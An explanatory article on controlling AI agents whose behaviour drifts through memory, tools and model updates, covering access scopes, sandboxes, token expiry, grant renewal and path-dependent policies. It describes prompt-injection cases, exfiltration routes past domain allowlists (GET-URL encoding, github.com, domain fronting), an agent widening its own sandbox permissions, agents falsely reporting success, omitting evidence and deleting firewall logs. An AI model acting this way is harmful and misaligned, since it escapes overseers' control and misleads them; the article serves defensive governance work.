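# Governing AI agents that change their own behaviour: the limits of access scopes, expiry dates and one-time risk assessments

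## What an adaptive AI agent is and how a company controls one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to complete a task, such as answering support tickets, repairing faulty code or preparing market reports. Before an agent starts work, the company usually reviews its risks once (a one-time assessment), grants it a fixed list of permitted systems, data and actions (its access scope), and sets an expiry date on which the permission lapses unless someone renews it. This arrangement comes from ordinary software, whose behaviour changes little unless somebody installs a new version. Many agents also change in other ways. Some keep notes on past tasks and consult them later, some write small programs for their own reuse, and some retrain the underlying model on their own results. Any lasting change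 of this kind, once the agent is in service, is an adaptation. It can alter what the agent tends to do while all its permissions stay valid.

### The parts of an agent and how they change

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) lists the usual components of an agent: a language model that picks the next step, tools such as database queries, web requests and email, a long-term memory and, in many cases, checks that the agent applies to its own output. Each task produces an execution path, which is the sequence of steps the agent takes. A customer service agent might retrieve a ticket, look up the account, draft a reply, compare the draft with a policy and send it. The model chooses each step based on the previous results, so the same agent may follow a different path on the same task tomorrow. This variation is normal and is not yet adaptation, although a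 lasting shift in behaviour can look the same from outside for some time.

A compact notation for the lasting changes comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They write the changeable parts of an agent as

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

where M is the model, mem the memory, T the tools and W the workflow, meaning the way the agent (or a group of agents) divides and orders the work. On a task the agent produces an action record τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₖ), in which situations s alternate with actions a. Afterwards it receives feedback r, either from its surroundings, such as a test result, or from its own critique. An update function f then turns the old parts into new ones:

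θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The agent uses the new parts in its next task, which leads to another update, so an agent that has finished a hundred tasks may have been updated a hundred times. Designers try to choose f to maximise the sum of u(τ, r) over all tasks, where u normally measures how well the agent performed. Permissions are not part of θ, so a valid credential does not show how many updates have taken place or what they did. Closeness to the approved behaviour is not counted in the sum unless the designer includes it in u.

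An update can change one part of an agent or several. Shao and colleagues describe a service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, and which starts offering refunds to customers who never asked for them. They also describe an agent that builds a tool from attractive code in a public repository, where the code contains a hidden flaw that leaks data. In one of the model-training methods they examined, a single model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them. For workflows, a search procedure tries many arrangements of the steps and uses the results to find better ones. All of these changes can happen without an attacker. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) covers the same components and sorts the methods by timing, from retraining on examples or rewards to changes made while the agent is running.

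What a company should watch depends partly on how common each route is. Kaptein and colleagues call self-modification through code "an emerging rather than universal concern", because most agents in companies cannot run arbitrary code. Persistent memory, the stored text or data that an agent carries from one session to the next, is much more common. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), it has become a standard component of agents in production: coding assistants reuse stored information about a codebase, browsing agents retain their history, and personal assistants keep their users' preferences. In a typical company, mem is therefore the part of θ most likely to change.

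*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) shows how that can work with a model whose weights (the numbers fixed by training) never change. When a conversation ends, the agent learns whether the outcome was right and, in one version of the experiment, also receives the correct solution to a failed task. It then writes one rule, in the form "when this happens, do that", to an external store. During later tasks, it searches the store and reads the rules that seem relevant. Automatic processes prune old rules, reconcile conflicting ones and derive new rules that no agent contributed. No human curated the store in these experiments.

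### Why companies want agents to adapt

Without such a mechanism, an agent that works out a difficult request today starts from zero when the request returns tomorrow. Tablan and colleagues, whose employer sells agent memory, argue that retraining is too expensive for many organisations. It requires training equipment, risks "catastrophic forgetting" (the loss of old abilities while the model acquires new ones), and calls for new evaluation and safety work after every update. Memory avoids these problems, but it also lets an agent change without a new evaluation. A company that reviews an agent again after retraining but treats memory as ordinary operation will miss the more common kind of change.

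Adaptation improves agents' performance enough to explain the demand for it. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) raised an agent's average success from 28.8% to 49.4% by letting it see its earlier attempts, although the agent also skipped checks more often. *Your AI Agent Isn’t a Static Artifact. It’s Growing Up*, an essay on Radar, the commentary site of the technology publisher O'Reilly, says an agent that could not adapt "wouldn't be worth deploying".

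### Four sources of changed behaviour

Switching off memory and retraining would give up those gains and still not guarantee stable behaviour, because the supplier may alter the model, the agent's inputs may change, or somebody may manipulate the agent.

Most companies reach a model over the internet, through an address that the supplier operates. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that suppliers revise the model's weights, its safety policies and the systems that run it without changing that address. Specifying a model by a general name gives little protection against these changes. *Silent Updates* (2026), a review of nine suppliers, gives the example of "deepseek-chat", a name that has been in continuous use since May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. All nine suppliers also offer dated or numbered names, but only two publish a central list showing which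 version each general name currently refers to.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for unannounced changes to models by sending hourly requests to 189 model addresses for more than four months and comparing the probabilities that the models assigned to a single piece of text. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights, where a customer might expect the most stability. The changes are unconfirmed because the two suppliers whose replies the paper reports would not give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

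Suppliers can be slow to recognise the effects of their own changes. In April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to several changes it had made. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which it added on 16 April and withdrew four days later because the instruction had hurt the quality of the code. Anthropic had begun investigating user reports in early March, but at first it struggled to tell them from normal variation in feedback and did not reproduce the problems in its internal tests.

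A company may also replace the agent's model. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, in which 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the previous twelve months. A company knows when a planned replacement happens, so it can retest the system then, as technology leaders advise in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026).

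Changed inputs are harder to notice, because the agent may be doing what it did before. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule events in a calendar service that listed participants under "attendees", then renamed that field "guests". In one run, an agent with the earlier task in its history kept writing "attendees". The service accepted the request but stored an event without participants, and the agent reported success. The same model without that history used the new name and succeeded.

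In a case like this, memory and a changed environment cause the failure together, and the falling success rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) raises the same difficulty for any test that follows an agent through a stream of tasks. A company can isolate the effect of memory by running a fixed set of test tasks with the accumulated memory and again with an empty one, several times each because single runs vary. A consistent gap between the two comes from memory. If the agent with an empty memory also does worse than it did at approval, the company should look at the model or the tools.

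Attackers most often manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email whose text leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. If the agent saves such text to persistent memory, the text can keep affecting its behaviour after the email is gone. According to *DriftGuard*, filters that inspect each prompt and response largely miss failures that originate in memory.

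The right repair depends on what caused the agent's behaviour to change. A company can delete a bad rule from the agent's memory, ask its supplier for a dated version of the model, correct the agent's out-of-date notes about a tool, or close the route by which an attacker's text came in. Each of these repairs does little against the other causes.

### Identity, permission and the things to be controlled

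Access control begins with authentication, which identifies the program making a request, and authorisation, which determines what that program may do. To authenticate, the agent presents a credential, often a token (a string of characters that the receiving system can verify). Similarly, an office badge identifies its holder, while a separate list determines which doors it opens. Neither authentication nor authorisation assesses what the agent does with its access.

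Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The principle is hard to apply to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Adaptation makes this harder because the useful actions change as the agent learns. A tight scope stops the agent from using some of what it has learnt, but loosening it permits behaviour that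 nobody reviewed. The institute has not yet settled the question. By November 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had published a summary of the comments it received and was still asking for more on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the title uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI").

Delegation means that one party lets another act with some of its authority, as when an employee asks an agent to move a meeting and the agent uses the employee's right to edit the calendar. If the agent has more authority than the person asking, that person can get it to do things they are not allowed to do themselves. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the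 firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

These controls cover network access, shared data and communication channels. Network access determines which outside systems an agent can reach, including search services, websites and code repositories. Shared data are the databases, documents and memory stores that the agent reads or writes alongside other people and programs. A communication channel is any route by which the agent can pass information to a person or another agent, such as email, chat or a shared file. Shared data and communication channels overlap, so a learnt habit can pass between agents that never exchange a message. In the system that Tablan and colleagues tested, whatever one agent writes to memory becomes available to every agent connected to the same store, and a model reading rules that a different model had built up solved more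 tasks than it did alone.

### A research agent six weeks after approval

*Behavioral Credentials* (2026), an article by Wendi Soto on O'Reilly Radar, describes a hypothetical company that builds a research agent to analyse market trends and draft internal briefs. During the review, the agent queries approved data sources, expresses uncertainty where the evidence is ambiguous and attributes its claims properly. On that basis, the company issues the agent's credentials and deploys it.

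Six weeks later, the agent sends a growing share of its queries to secondary search services it did not originally use. It expresses certainty on questions where it used to hedge. Its citations remain accurate, but its briefs increasingly omit conflicting evidence that the agent would have included when it was approved. Its credentials are still valid, and it passes every authentication check. In this scenario, nobody attacked the agent or altered the model's weights; the change came from accumulated context, memory and interactions.

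Soto invented the case to make an argument, so it is not evidence of how often such failures happen. Soto also tells readers the cause, which a real company would have to find from the same symptoms, with four possible sources to consider. An access scope could have prevented only one of the two main symptoms. A scope limited to the approved data sources would have blocked the new search services, but no list of permitted systems could have stopped the agent from leaving out evidence, because that required no new access.

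Soto argues that authentication and authorisation leave a question unanswered: "Does it still behave like the system that earned that access?" To answer it, a company needs a baseline, which is a record of how the approved agent behaved. The company can then measure behavioural drift, a shift over time in what the agent tends to do, and must decide how much to accept. In the later Radar essay, Soto proposes asking whether the agent is changing in the expected way and at the expected rate, rather than whether its behaviour is identical, because a useful agent should behave differently than it did on its first day. By that test, the research agent's new search services might pass as learning, but the missing evidence would be much harder to excuse.

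## How access scopes and expiry dates work, and what they limit

An access scope could have kept Soto's research agent away from its new search services, but only if something enforced it. A component between the agent and the resource has to compare each request with the scope's list and refuse anything not on it. How well this works depends largely on where the component runs. An instruction in the agent's prompt offers little protection, because it relies on the same model that has drifted to follow it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes checks inside the agent's own program as the most common method in practice, but structurally the weakest, since the same team changes the agent and its checks in the same release, and one fault can disable both. Oswal and Cadeddu's company is building a control system that runs outside the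 agent, and they report no evaluation of it, but their argument about where checks should run applies to any product.

### Network access

A company can limit network access by running the agent in an isolated environment with one way out, through a gateway that holds a list of permitted destinations. Anthropic documents an arrangement of this kind, a "sandbox", for the shell commands that Claude Code runs on a user's machine. On Linux it works like this:

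1. The operating system starts the command in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections that leads nowhere.
2. Claude Code directs the command's traffic to a proxy, a relay program that runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy compares the hostname that the command asks for with lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty.
4. If the host is on neither list, the user usually decides, or in one mode a separate model does. Under the strict setting the proxy refuses without asking anyone.
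5. The proxy looks up the address of an allowed host and refuses the connection if the name leads only to the machine itself or to certain other local addresses.

A program inside the sandbox that ignores the proxy cannot connect even to an allowed host. Most database clients fail there for this reason. The restriction also stops an agent from gaining a new route to the internet just by writing a tool that opens its own connection.

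OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes similar controls for Codex, the company's coding agent. Setup scripts run with full internet access, but the agent that runs after them has none unless the customer turns it on. The customer can then restrict the agent to a list of permitted domains and to requests that fetch information (the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods), which blocks ordinary uploads. The agent can still send out a short message by including it in the address of a GET request.

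The list can also grow, because when a Claude Code user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the host stays allowed in later sessions. After some months, the scope may consist largely of approvals that people gave one at a time, during other work, and that nobody has reviewed as a whole.

Anthropic's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. Claude's tool for fetching web pages follows different rules, so it may still be able to reach a host that the sandbox blocks. A company that wants one boundary around everything has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic recommends.

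### Shared data

An agent can access a database or document store with a user's permissions or with its own. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, gives agents their own accounts and supports both. To use a user's permissions, the agent needs the user to sign in. It then receives a token that combines its own identity with the permissions the user has delegated, and it can open only what the user is allowed to open and has consented to let it access. An agent using its own permissions works without a user, and its access depends on the roles an administrator has assigned to it.

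Whether an agent borrows its user's authority or has its own roles determines what it can access if its behaviour drifts. With borrowed authority, its access depends on the user, so it can open far more when serving the finance director than when serving an intern. An agent with its own roles has the same access in both conversations unless another check depends on who is asking.

In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, an agent that acts on its own authority gets access in four steps. First, the hosting service proves to Entra, Microsoft's identity service, that it may act for a class of agents. Entra then issues a token for the individual agent. The hosting service exchanges this for a second token that works at only one destination, such as Azure's storage service. Finally, the destination verifies the token and checks the agent's roles before deciding whether to allow the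 request. The agent therefore can't use a storage token to reach the email service, or a role on one storage account to open another. The separation is looser during development, when all unpublished agents in a project share one identity and so have the same roles.

Many agents also search a large collection of documents and place the most relevant passages in the model's context, the text that the model can read while it works. Here the filter has to run at retrieval, before the model sees anything. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* recommends returning only what both the agent and the requesting user may read:

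readable = A ∩ U

where A is the set of documents open to the agent and U the set open to the user. If the agent may read sales and finance records and the user may read finance and personnel records, the search returns finance records only. A filter on the finished answer would come too late, because the model could have paraphrased or combined the forbidden passages by then. Okta, which sells identity software, also recommends separating operations on the same record, such as reading from writing and summarising from exporting, while noting that the possible level of detail depends on how a company has organised its data.

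Persistent memory needs the same treatment because it is another collection the agent searches. To keep memory separate for each user or project, a program outside the model labels every note with the task's user or project when the agent saves it. The program then limits each later search to notes with the current label, so other notes never reach the model. If the model could choose the label, the separation would depend on the same behaviour it is meant to contain.

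Strict separation by project would end the exchange of learnt rules that helped Tablan and colleagues' agents. A company might keep a private store for each project and copy selected rules to a common one, but it would need someone to review them first.

### Communication channels

A company can limit a communication channel by restricting whom the agent may address and what form its messages may take. Identity services offer coarser limits. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a running log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that the service of the same name lists permissions for sending and receiving through email, document comments, Teams chats and Teams channels. An administrator can therefore give an agent access to one channel without opening the others.

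Permission to send email does not by itself limit who can receive it. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that network rules and gateways usually work at the wrong level for agents, because what matters is the contents of a request, such as the recipient, the amount of money or the class of record. In their design, the agent must submit each proposed action to an outside policy engine, which can check the recipient against a list of permitted people and agents before the email is sent. People have to write that list and update it when the agent gains a legitimate new correspondent.

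Restricting the format of an agent's messages limits how much information it can pass on. Suppose an agent may send a colleague's agent only one of four statuses and a six-digit ticket number. That gives 4 × 1,000,000 possible messages, so each carries at most about 22 bits of information. A free-text message of 500 characters drawn from an alphabet of 64 can carry up to 500 × 6 = 3,000 bits, enough for a customer's details or a set of instructions to the receiving agent. An agent could still send those 3,000 bits in the fixed format by using ticket numbers as a code, but this would be slow because it would take 137 messages, and a daily message limit would cap how much it could leak each day. Fixed formats suit routine handovers much better than they suit a research agent, whose job is to write prose.

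### Why a hard limit survives drift

The case for scoping is strongest where a company knows least about how its agent will change. Let θ stand, as before, for the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, let P(θ) be the set of actions that such an agent might attempt, and let S be the set that its scope permits. If every action has to pass an outside check against S, the actions that take effect belong to

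P(θ) ∩ S

which is always a part of S, whatever θ becomes. An agent without write access to the payroll database cannot alter a salary after one memory update or after ten thousand. The company does not need a baseline, a measure of drift or a correct guess about whether the supplier, the memory or an attacker caused the change. A statistical monitor needs time to gather evidence and will sometimes raise false alarms, whereas a refused connection takes effect on the first attempt.

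Anthropic makes the same point about its sandbox. Claude Code judges a command from its text before running it, but the operating system enforces the boundary on the running process, so the boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run". Enforcing limits outside the model also helps against manipulation. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes blocking the effects an injected instruction is meant to cause, so that the defence does not have to recognise the instruction. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits, because alignment is a property of the model, while the agent's authority comes from how it is deployed.

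The argument requires that every action must pass the check, that the agent cannot tamper with the check, and that the agent cannot enlarge S. Each condition can fail, and Anthropic's sandbox shows that the last two take considerable work to secure. A command that could edit Claude Code's settings might grant itself permissions or add a helper program that later runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore blocks writes to those settings, to the folders that hold the agent's skills and helper programs, and to the files that run when a shell starts. Turning off file isolation removes this protection, and Anthropic warns that a command can then write files that widen its access on the next run.

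An agent may also enlarge S by asking. In Microsoft's system, an agent can request additional access from approvers designated by the administrator. Approvers who grant these requests too readily undo the limit, even though the process is legitimate. Some platforms therefore make certain permissions unavailable to agents. Microsoft blocks a set of high-risk permissions for agents in Graph, the interface to its customers' mail, files and directories, and does not allow agents' user accounts to hold privileged administrator roles.

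Removing a tool does not always remove the capability it gave an agent. An agent that loses its email tool can still send a message if it can post to websites. Similarly, Claude Code's web tool can reach hosts that the sandbox denies to shell commands. The company has to decide which effects to rule out, then block every way the agent could produce them.

A company that reads the records of refused actions can get an early sign of change for very little extra effort, since an agent that starts to attempt actions outside its scope may well have drifted. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the policy engine refuses any type of action that nobody has defined and records the attempt for an operator. The record contains the names of the action's parameters but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive. Repeated attempts are counted in one row, since an agent may otherwise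 retry until it fills the log.

### What permitted access still allows

An access scope guarantees that an agent can do nothing worse than the worst action the scope permits. It does not control which permitted actions the agent takes, and in practice the permitted actions often include some that can do serious harm.

A list of permitted domains can still let an agent leak data if one of those domains accepts arbitrary data. OpenAI's page describes an attack in which a bug report includes a script that supposedly reproduces the bug but actually sends the latest code change to an outside website. A list of permitted domains stops this attack if it omits that website. However, OpenAI's ready-made list for common programming needs includes github.com, where anyone can open an account and receive text, so an attacker could rewrite the script to send the code there. Docker, which makes software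 for running programs in isolated containers, and Anthropic both warn that agents could use broad domains such as github.com to send data out.

A gateway that does not decrypt traffic can read little more than the name of the requested host. A program can exploit this limit through "domain fronting", in which it names a permitted host in the visible part of the connection and a different one in the encrypted part. A service that handles both hosts may then pass the request to the hidden one. A company can install a gateway that decrypts and inspects traffic, as Anthropic advises where the risk justifies it. The company can then write a rule for a particular code repository instead of all of github.com, but it must also protect a machine that can read all of the agent's encrypted traffic.

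Over-shared folders create a similar problem inside the company. A reply in the forum discussion *Prevent oversharing with Co Pilot* cites Microsoft's documentation, which says that Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, shows users only what they already have permission to see. Copilot therefore applies the permissions correctly, including any that were set by mistake. Microsoft offers reports that look for typical mistakes: public links, groups with too many members, and folders that no longer follow the permissions of the site that holds them. Before companies had assistants that search every file a user can open, a wrongly shared salary sheet could sit unread for years because nobody knew where it was. An agent can now show it to an employee who asks an ordinary question about pay.

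Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, a trade press article, recommends excluding risky sites from Copilot while administrators fix the sites' permissions. People keep their own access in the meantime. Microsoft (2026) announced a stronger version in July. Such exclusions depart from the idea that an assistant should see whatever its user sees, but they are justified because an agent reads much faster than most employees.

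The hardest gap to close is that an agent can remember information after losing permission to read its source. Suppose an agent has access to a folder of contract terms on day 10 and saves a note that a certain supplier accepts a 12% discount. On day 20 the company withdraws the agent's access to the folder. On day 30 a user who was never allowed to see the contracts asks what the supplier might accept, and the agent answers from its note. The access checks on the folder work correctly but don't prevent this, because the agent never opens the folder again. Okta makes the related point that a company cannot recall sensitive data once it has entered a model's context.

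To prevent this, the program that manages memory would have to record the source of each note and check the current permissions for that source whenever the agent retrieves the note, or delete the note when access to the source ends. Either approach works reasonably well for text copied from one document. Both are harder to apply when automatic processes derive a new rule from dozens of earlier notes, because the rule may reveal something about a document it does not mention. Keeping a separate memory for each project limits the damage to that project, but the note remains available to everyone in it.

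All these examples involve single requests that a scope permits. Tallam adds that ordinary access systems check each request separately, so they also miss harmful sequences of permitted requests. The theory of run-time checking makes this limit precise.

### How long a token works

Expiry dates limit how long access lasts, whatever the scope allows. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting programs access, a program that acts for a signed-in user commonly receives two tokens. It presents the access token with its requests. When that token expires, the program sends the refresh token to the identity service and receives a new pair. Microsoft gives its office applications access tokens that last one hour. Its refresh tokens last 90 days by default, or 24 hours for one type of web application.

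An agent acting for a user can keep getting new access tokens as long as the user's original sign-in remains valid. If the agent is in continuous use, such as working every day, its access can last beyond 90 days, until somebody revokes it. An agent that acts on its own authority has no user sign-in to refresh, so its hosting service authenticates again and requests another access token.

Consider an agent that takes one action every ten seconds. Within the life of a one-hour token it takes

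3,600 seconds ÷ 10 seconds = 360 actions

If the company discovers a problem after ten minutes but cannot cancel the token, 300 of those actions are still to come. Many access tokens are signed documents that the receiving system can verify without contacting the issuer. This keeps requests fast, but the receiving system may not learn that a token has been revoked. The British Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy*, which governs applications in the ministry's identity system, keeps the one-hour setting for this reason. If a thief took an eight-hour token, the ministry could not end the session until the token expired.

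Long-lived tokens can still be revoked quickly. Microsoft may extend a token's life to between 24 and 28 hours when the program and the resource both support "continuous access evaluation", which notifies the resource of critical events such as a disabled account or a changed password. The resource can then reject the token in near real time. Graslie cautions in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that this coverage has gaps, which Microsoft documents. If a notification doesn't arrive, the token can keep working until it expires, so a longer life increases the risk.

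Oswal and Cadeddu instead use credentials that last only minutes. They also add a kill switch that the policy engine checks before every action, so revocation takes effect at the next action without waiting for the credential to expire. However, every action has to wait for this check, and the agents stop if the policy engine fails.

| Token lifetime | Where it occurs | Actions at one every ten seconds |
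|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Example of the short lifetimes favoured by Oswal and Cadeddu | 30 |
| 1 hour | Usual access token at Microsoft | 360 |
| 8 hours | Setting that the Ministry of Justice rejects | 2,880 |
| 24 to 28 hours | Extended token at Microsoft, if no revocation signal arrives | 8,640 to 10,080 |

These figures describe the agent at its normal pace. A thief with a copy of the token can send requests much faster, and the one-hour limit restricts only how long the token works, so a separate rate limit is needed to restrict the number of actions. The one-hour limit also fails if the thief has taken the refresh token or the credential behind it. Claude Code can reduce that risk by giving commands a placeholder instead of the real credential. The proxy inserts the real credential only into requests to permitted hosts, which requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt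 the traffic. If the agent never sees the real credential, it also cannot save it to memory.

Short-lived tokens help protect against theft but do almost nothing to limit drift, because an agent whose behaviour has changed still holds a valid credential and can renew it as easily as before. Over a full day, it would use 24 one-hour tokens and take 8,640 actions without anyone having to make a decision.

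### When a grant ends

A token usually expires much sooner than the grant of access behind it. In Microsoft's system, an administrator can assemble an "access package" of group memberships, roles and permissions to use particular programs. The administrator can set who may request the package, who must approve it, when the access expires and whether anyone may extend it. The agent's sponsor, a person accountable for its access, receives a notice as the expiry date approaches and can request an extension, which may require new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access on the expiry date.

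That default helps with forgotten agents. Companies lose track of programs when projects end or staff leave, and an abandoned agent with live permissions is a convenient target for an attacker. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* states that permissions assigned directly, outside a package, do not expire. A separate policy, still in preview, deals with idle agents, so a drifting agent that works every day never triggers it. According to the log of documentation changes, the policy notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455.

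Now suppose a company grants an agent access for 90 days and the agent's behaviour changes on day 42, which is when Soto's research agent showed its new habits. The grant has

90 − 42 = 48 days

left to run. During that time, an agent working continuously at one action every ten seconds would use 1,152 one-hour tokens and take 414,720 actions, all with valid permission. Had the company issued 30-day grants instead, the change would have fallen 12 days into the second one, with 18 days left. The number of renewals would rise from about four a year to about twelve.

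Even the 48-day limit holds only if somebody notices the change at renewal. Otherwise the agent gets another 90 days, and the period grows to 138 days.

### What a renewal checks

Renewing a token requires a valid credential or sign-in. To extend a Microsoft access package, a sponsor must request the extension and, if the policy requires approval, approvers must confirm that the access is still appropriate. The procedure does not include comparing the agent's current behaviour with the behaviour the approvers originally accepted. A careful sponsor might check this anyway, but the sponsor may be new. When a sponsor leaves the company, responsibility for the agent passes automatically to their manager, who may never have seen the agent at work.

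Microsoft provides a template for blocking sign-ins by agents that its security service rates as high-risk, which can interrupt an agent before its grant expires. However, policies aimed at agents do not cover an agent acting on a user's behalf, because the system then treats the user as the subject, according to the log of documentation changes. This control therefore misses agents that borrow a user's authority, which are the safer kind with respect to shared data. In May 2026, Microsoft staff told customers they could require owners to review periodically whether their agents were still needed and safe to use (Microsoft, 2026). The staff described these reviews as manual, with more automation to come.

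Memory survives a renewal because the identity service keeps the record of the grant, while the agent's notes are in another system. Extending the grant changes a date in that record and leaves θ unchanged. If a grant lapses and the company issues a new one a month later, the agent still resumes with everything it had learnt, including any note from a source that the new grant no longer covers. A company could clear the memory at each renewal, but this would remove the useful rules that justified having a memory along with the bad ones. It could also run behavioural tests before it extends the grant, though this takes considerably more work than confirming a date.

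### Renewal by date and renewal after a change

A calendar date arrives without anyone having to detect anything, even if the company has forgotten the agent, and it catches permissions that no longer have a purpose. But it isn't tied to changes in the agent. A company may spend an afternoon reviewing an agent that hasn't changed since its last review, while another agent goes through a hundred updates in the week after it was reviewed.

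A change, rather than a date, can trigger a new decision about access. In Foundry, an agent receives a new identity when a developer publishes it. The roles of the shared development identity do not carry over, so an administrator must grant each one again. Continuous access evaluation also responds to events, but these concern accounts and passwords, not the agent's memory or tools.

Oswal and Cadeddu would extend the idea to checking whether the agent's composition has changed since the company approved it. They have built this check as separate software and have not yet connected it to the checks on individual actions. A simple version would record a digital fingerprint of the model's version, the tools, the workflow and the main settings, and would suspend the grant when the fingerprint no longer matched. This would catch a new self-made tool or a planned change of model, but it would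 miss a supplier's unannounced revision of the model and any change outside the agent, such as the renamed calendar field in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

Since triggers can fail, a company does better to keep the date as well. Let G be the length of the grant, c the day of the change, p the probability that the trigger detects it and d the number of days until somebody then reviews the agent. The expected time that the changed agent spends at work before a review is

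p × d + (1 − p) × (G − c)

If the agent changes on day 42 of the 90-day grant, the expiry date alone leaves 48 days until a review. With a trigger that catches four changes in five and a review within one day of each catch, the expected wait falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 48 = 10.4 days. These values of p and d are invented for illustration. The formula also assumes that the review is good enough to recognise a harmful change; otherwise, the grant is just extended sooner.

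Memory is hard to handle with any trigger. An agent that saves a note after each task changes its fingerprint each time, so a strict rule would suspend it after every task, and the staff responsible for renewals would soon approve them without looking. A company could leave memory out of the fingerprint, but it would then miss the most common kind of adaptation. It could instead require a review after, say, every 500 new notes. That is practical but arbitrary, because one note containing a bad rule about refunds can matter more than 499 harmless notes about formatting.

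## What theory shows about checking one action at a time

Renewals and fingerprint checks happen between tasks. While an agent is working, the main control left is the check on each action, and an ordinary access system runs that check regardless of what the agent did before. It treats an email to an outside address the same way whether the agent has just read the weather forecast or the customer database. Security researchers described this limit, and a partial remedy, long before language models existed. Recent work applies their ideas to agents. One author argues that checks on single actions can never show whether an agent still behaves as it did when it was approved, but this is true only for some kinds of approval.

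### A policy that depends on the path

Kaptein and colleagues, whose company is developing software of this kind, describe a policy as a function that a program outside the agent evaluates before each step:

π(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity and what the company has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner. Pᵢ is the path so far, which consists of the completed steps, each with its type, input and output. The proposed action is s*, whose result is still unknown. Σ is the organisation's state, meaning relevant facts from outside this agent's path, such as which other agents have read which kinds of data. The function returns the probability that carrying out s* would violate the policy.

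The same inputs must always give the same output, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision from the log. A second language model that judges the first would not meet this condition. Kaptein and colleagues treat the second model's verdict as one more step in the path, which a policy can then take into account.

A company with n policies combines their results into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

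This is meant to be the probability that the action violates at least one policy. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a score of 0.65, so several low scores can together stop an action that no single policy would have stopped. The multiplication is also correct only if the policies are independent, and two rules about the same email rarely are. Depending on the score, the program allows the action, pauses it (to consult a person, for example) or blocks it. Tallam argues that agents need further outcomes, including changing the details of an action and undoing one that has already taken effect.

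Blocking every action would prevent all violations, but it would also prevent all useful work. Kaptein and colleagues therefore aim to maximise useful work while keeping the expected number of violating tasks within a budget the company chooses.

In this notation, ordinary access control is a very simple policy:

π(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) = 0 if the type of s* is on A's list of permitted actions, and 1 otherwise

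The path and the organisation's state appear on the left but do not affect the answer. The details of the action do not affect it either, although some systems, such as the policy engine that Oswal and Cadeddu propose, do check details like an email's recipient. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it returns no decision. *SARC* (2026) proposes its own framework and treats this account as complementary, because its framework sets out where in a system the checks should run and a path policy defines what they compute.

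### Customer records and an external email

Suppose a support agent is allowed to read customer records and send email to outside addresses, and needs both permissions for its job. Kaptein and colleagues use this combination as their basic example because neither step is a violation by itself, but together they may leak customer data.

To score the combination, the company labels its data by sensitivity, here from 0 to 10. For any external message, the leak policy returns the highest label on any data the agent has accessed during the task, divided by 10. For all other actions, it returns 0.

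| Step | Highest label so far | Access control | Leak policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the support ticket | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the customer's record | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Draft a reply | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Send it to an outside address | 8 | 0 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 |

If the agent had sent its email after opening the ticket but before reading the record, the leak policy would have given the email only 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, and access control would still have returned 0. Only the order of the actions would differ, and access control cannot take order into account. The leak policy can, and it requires the program to store just one number for the task, the highest label so far, rather than the whole path. According to Kaptein and colleagues, most rules that companies want reduce to a few stored values of this kind, such as whether a person has approved the task or how many steps the agent has taken.

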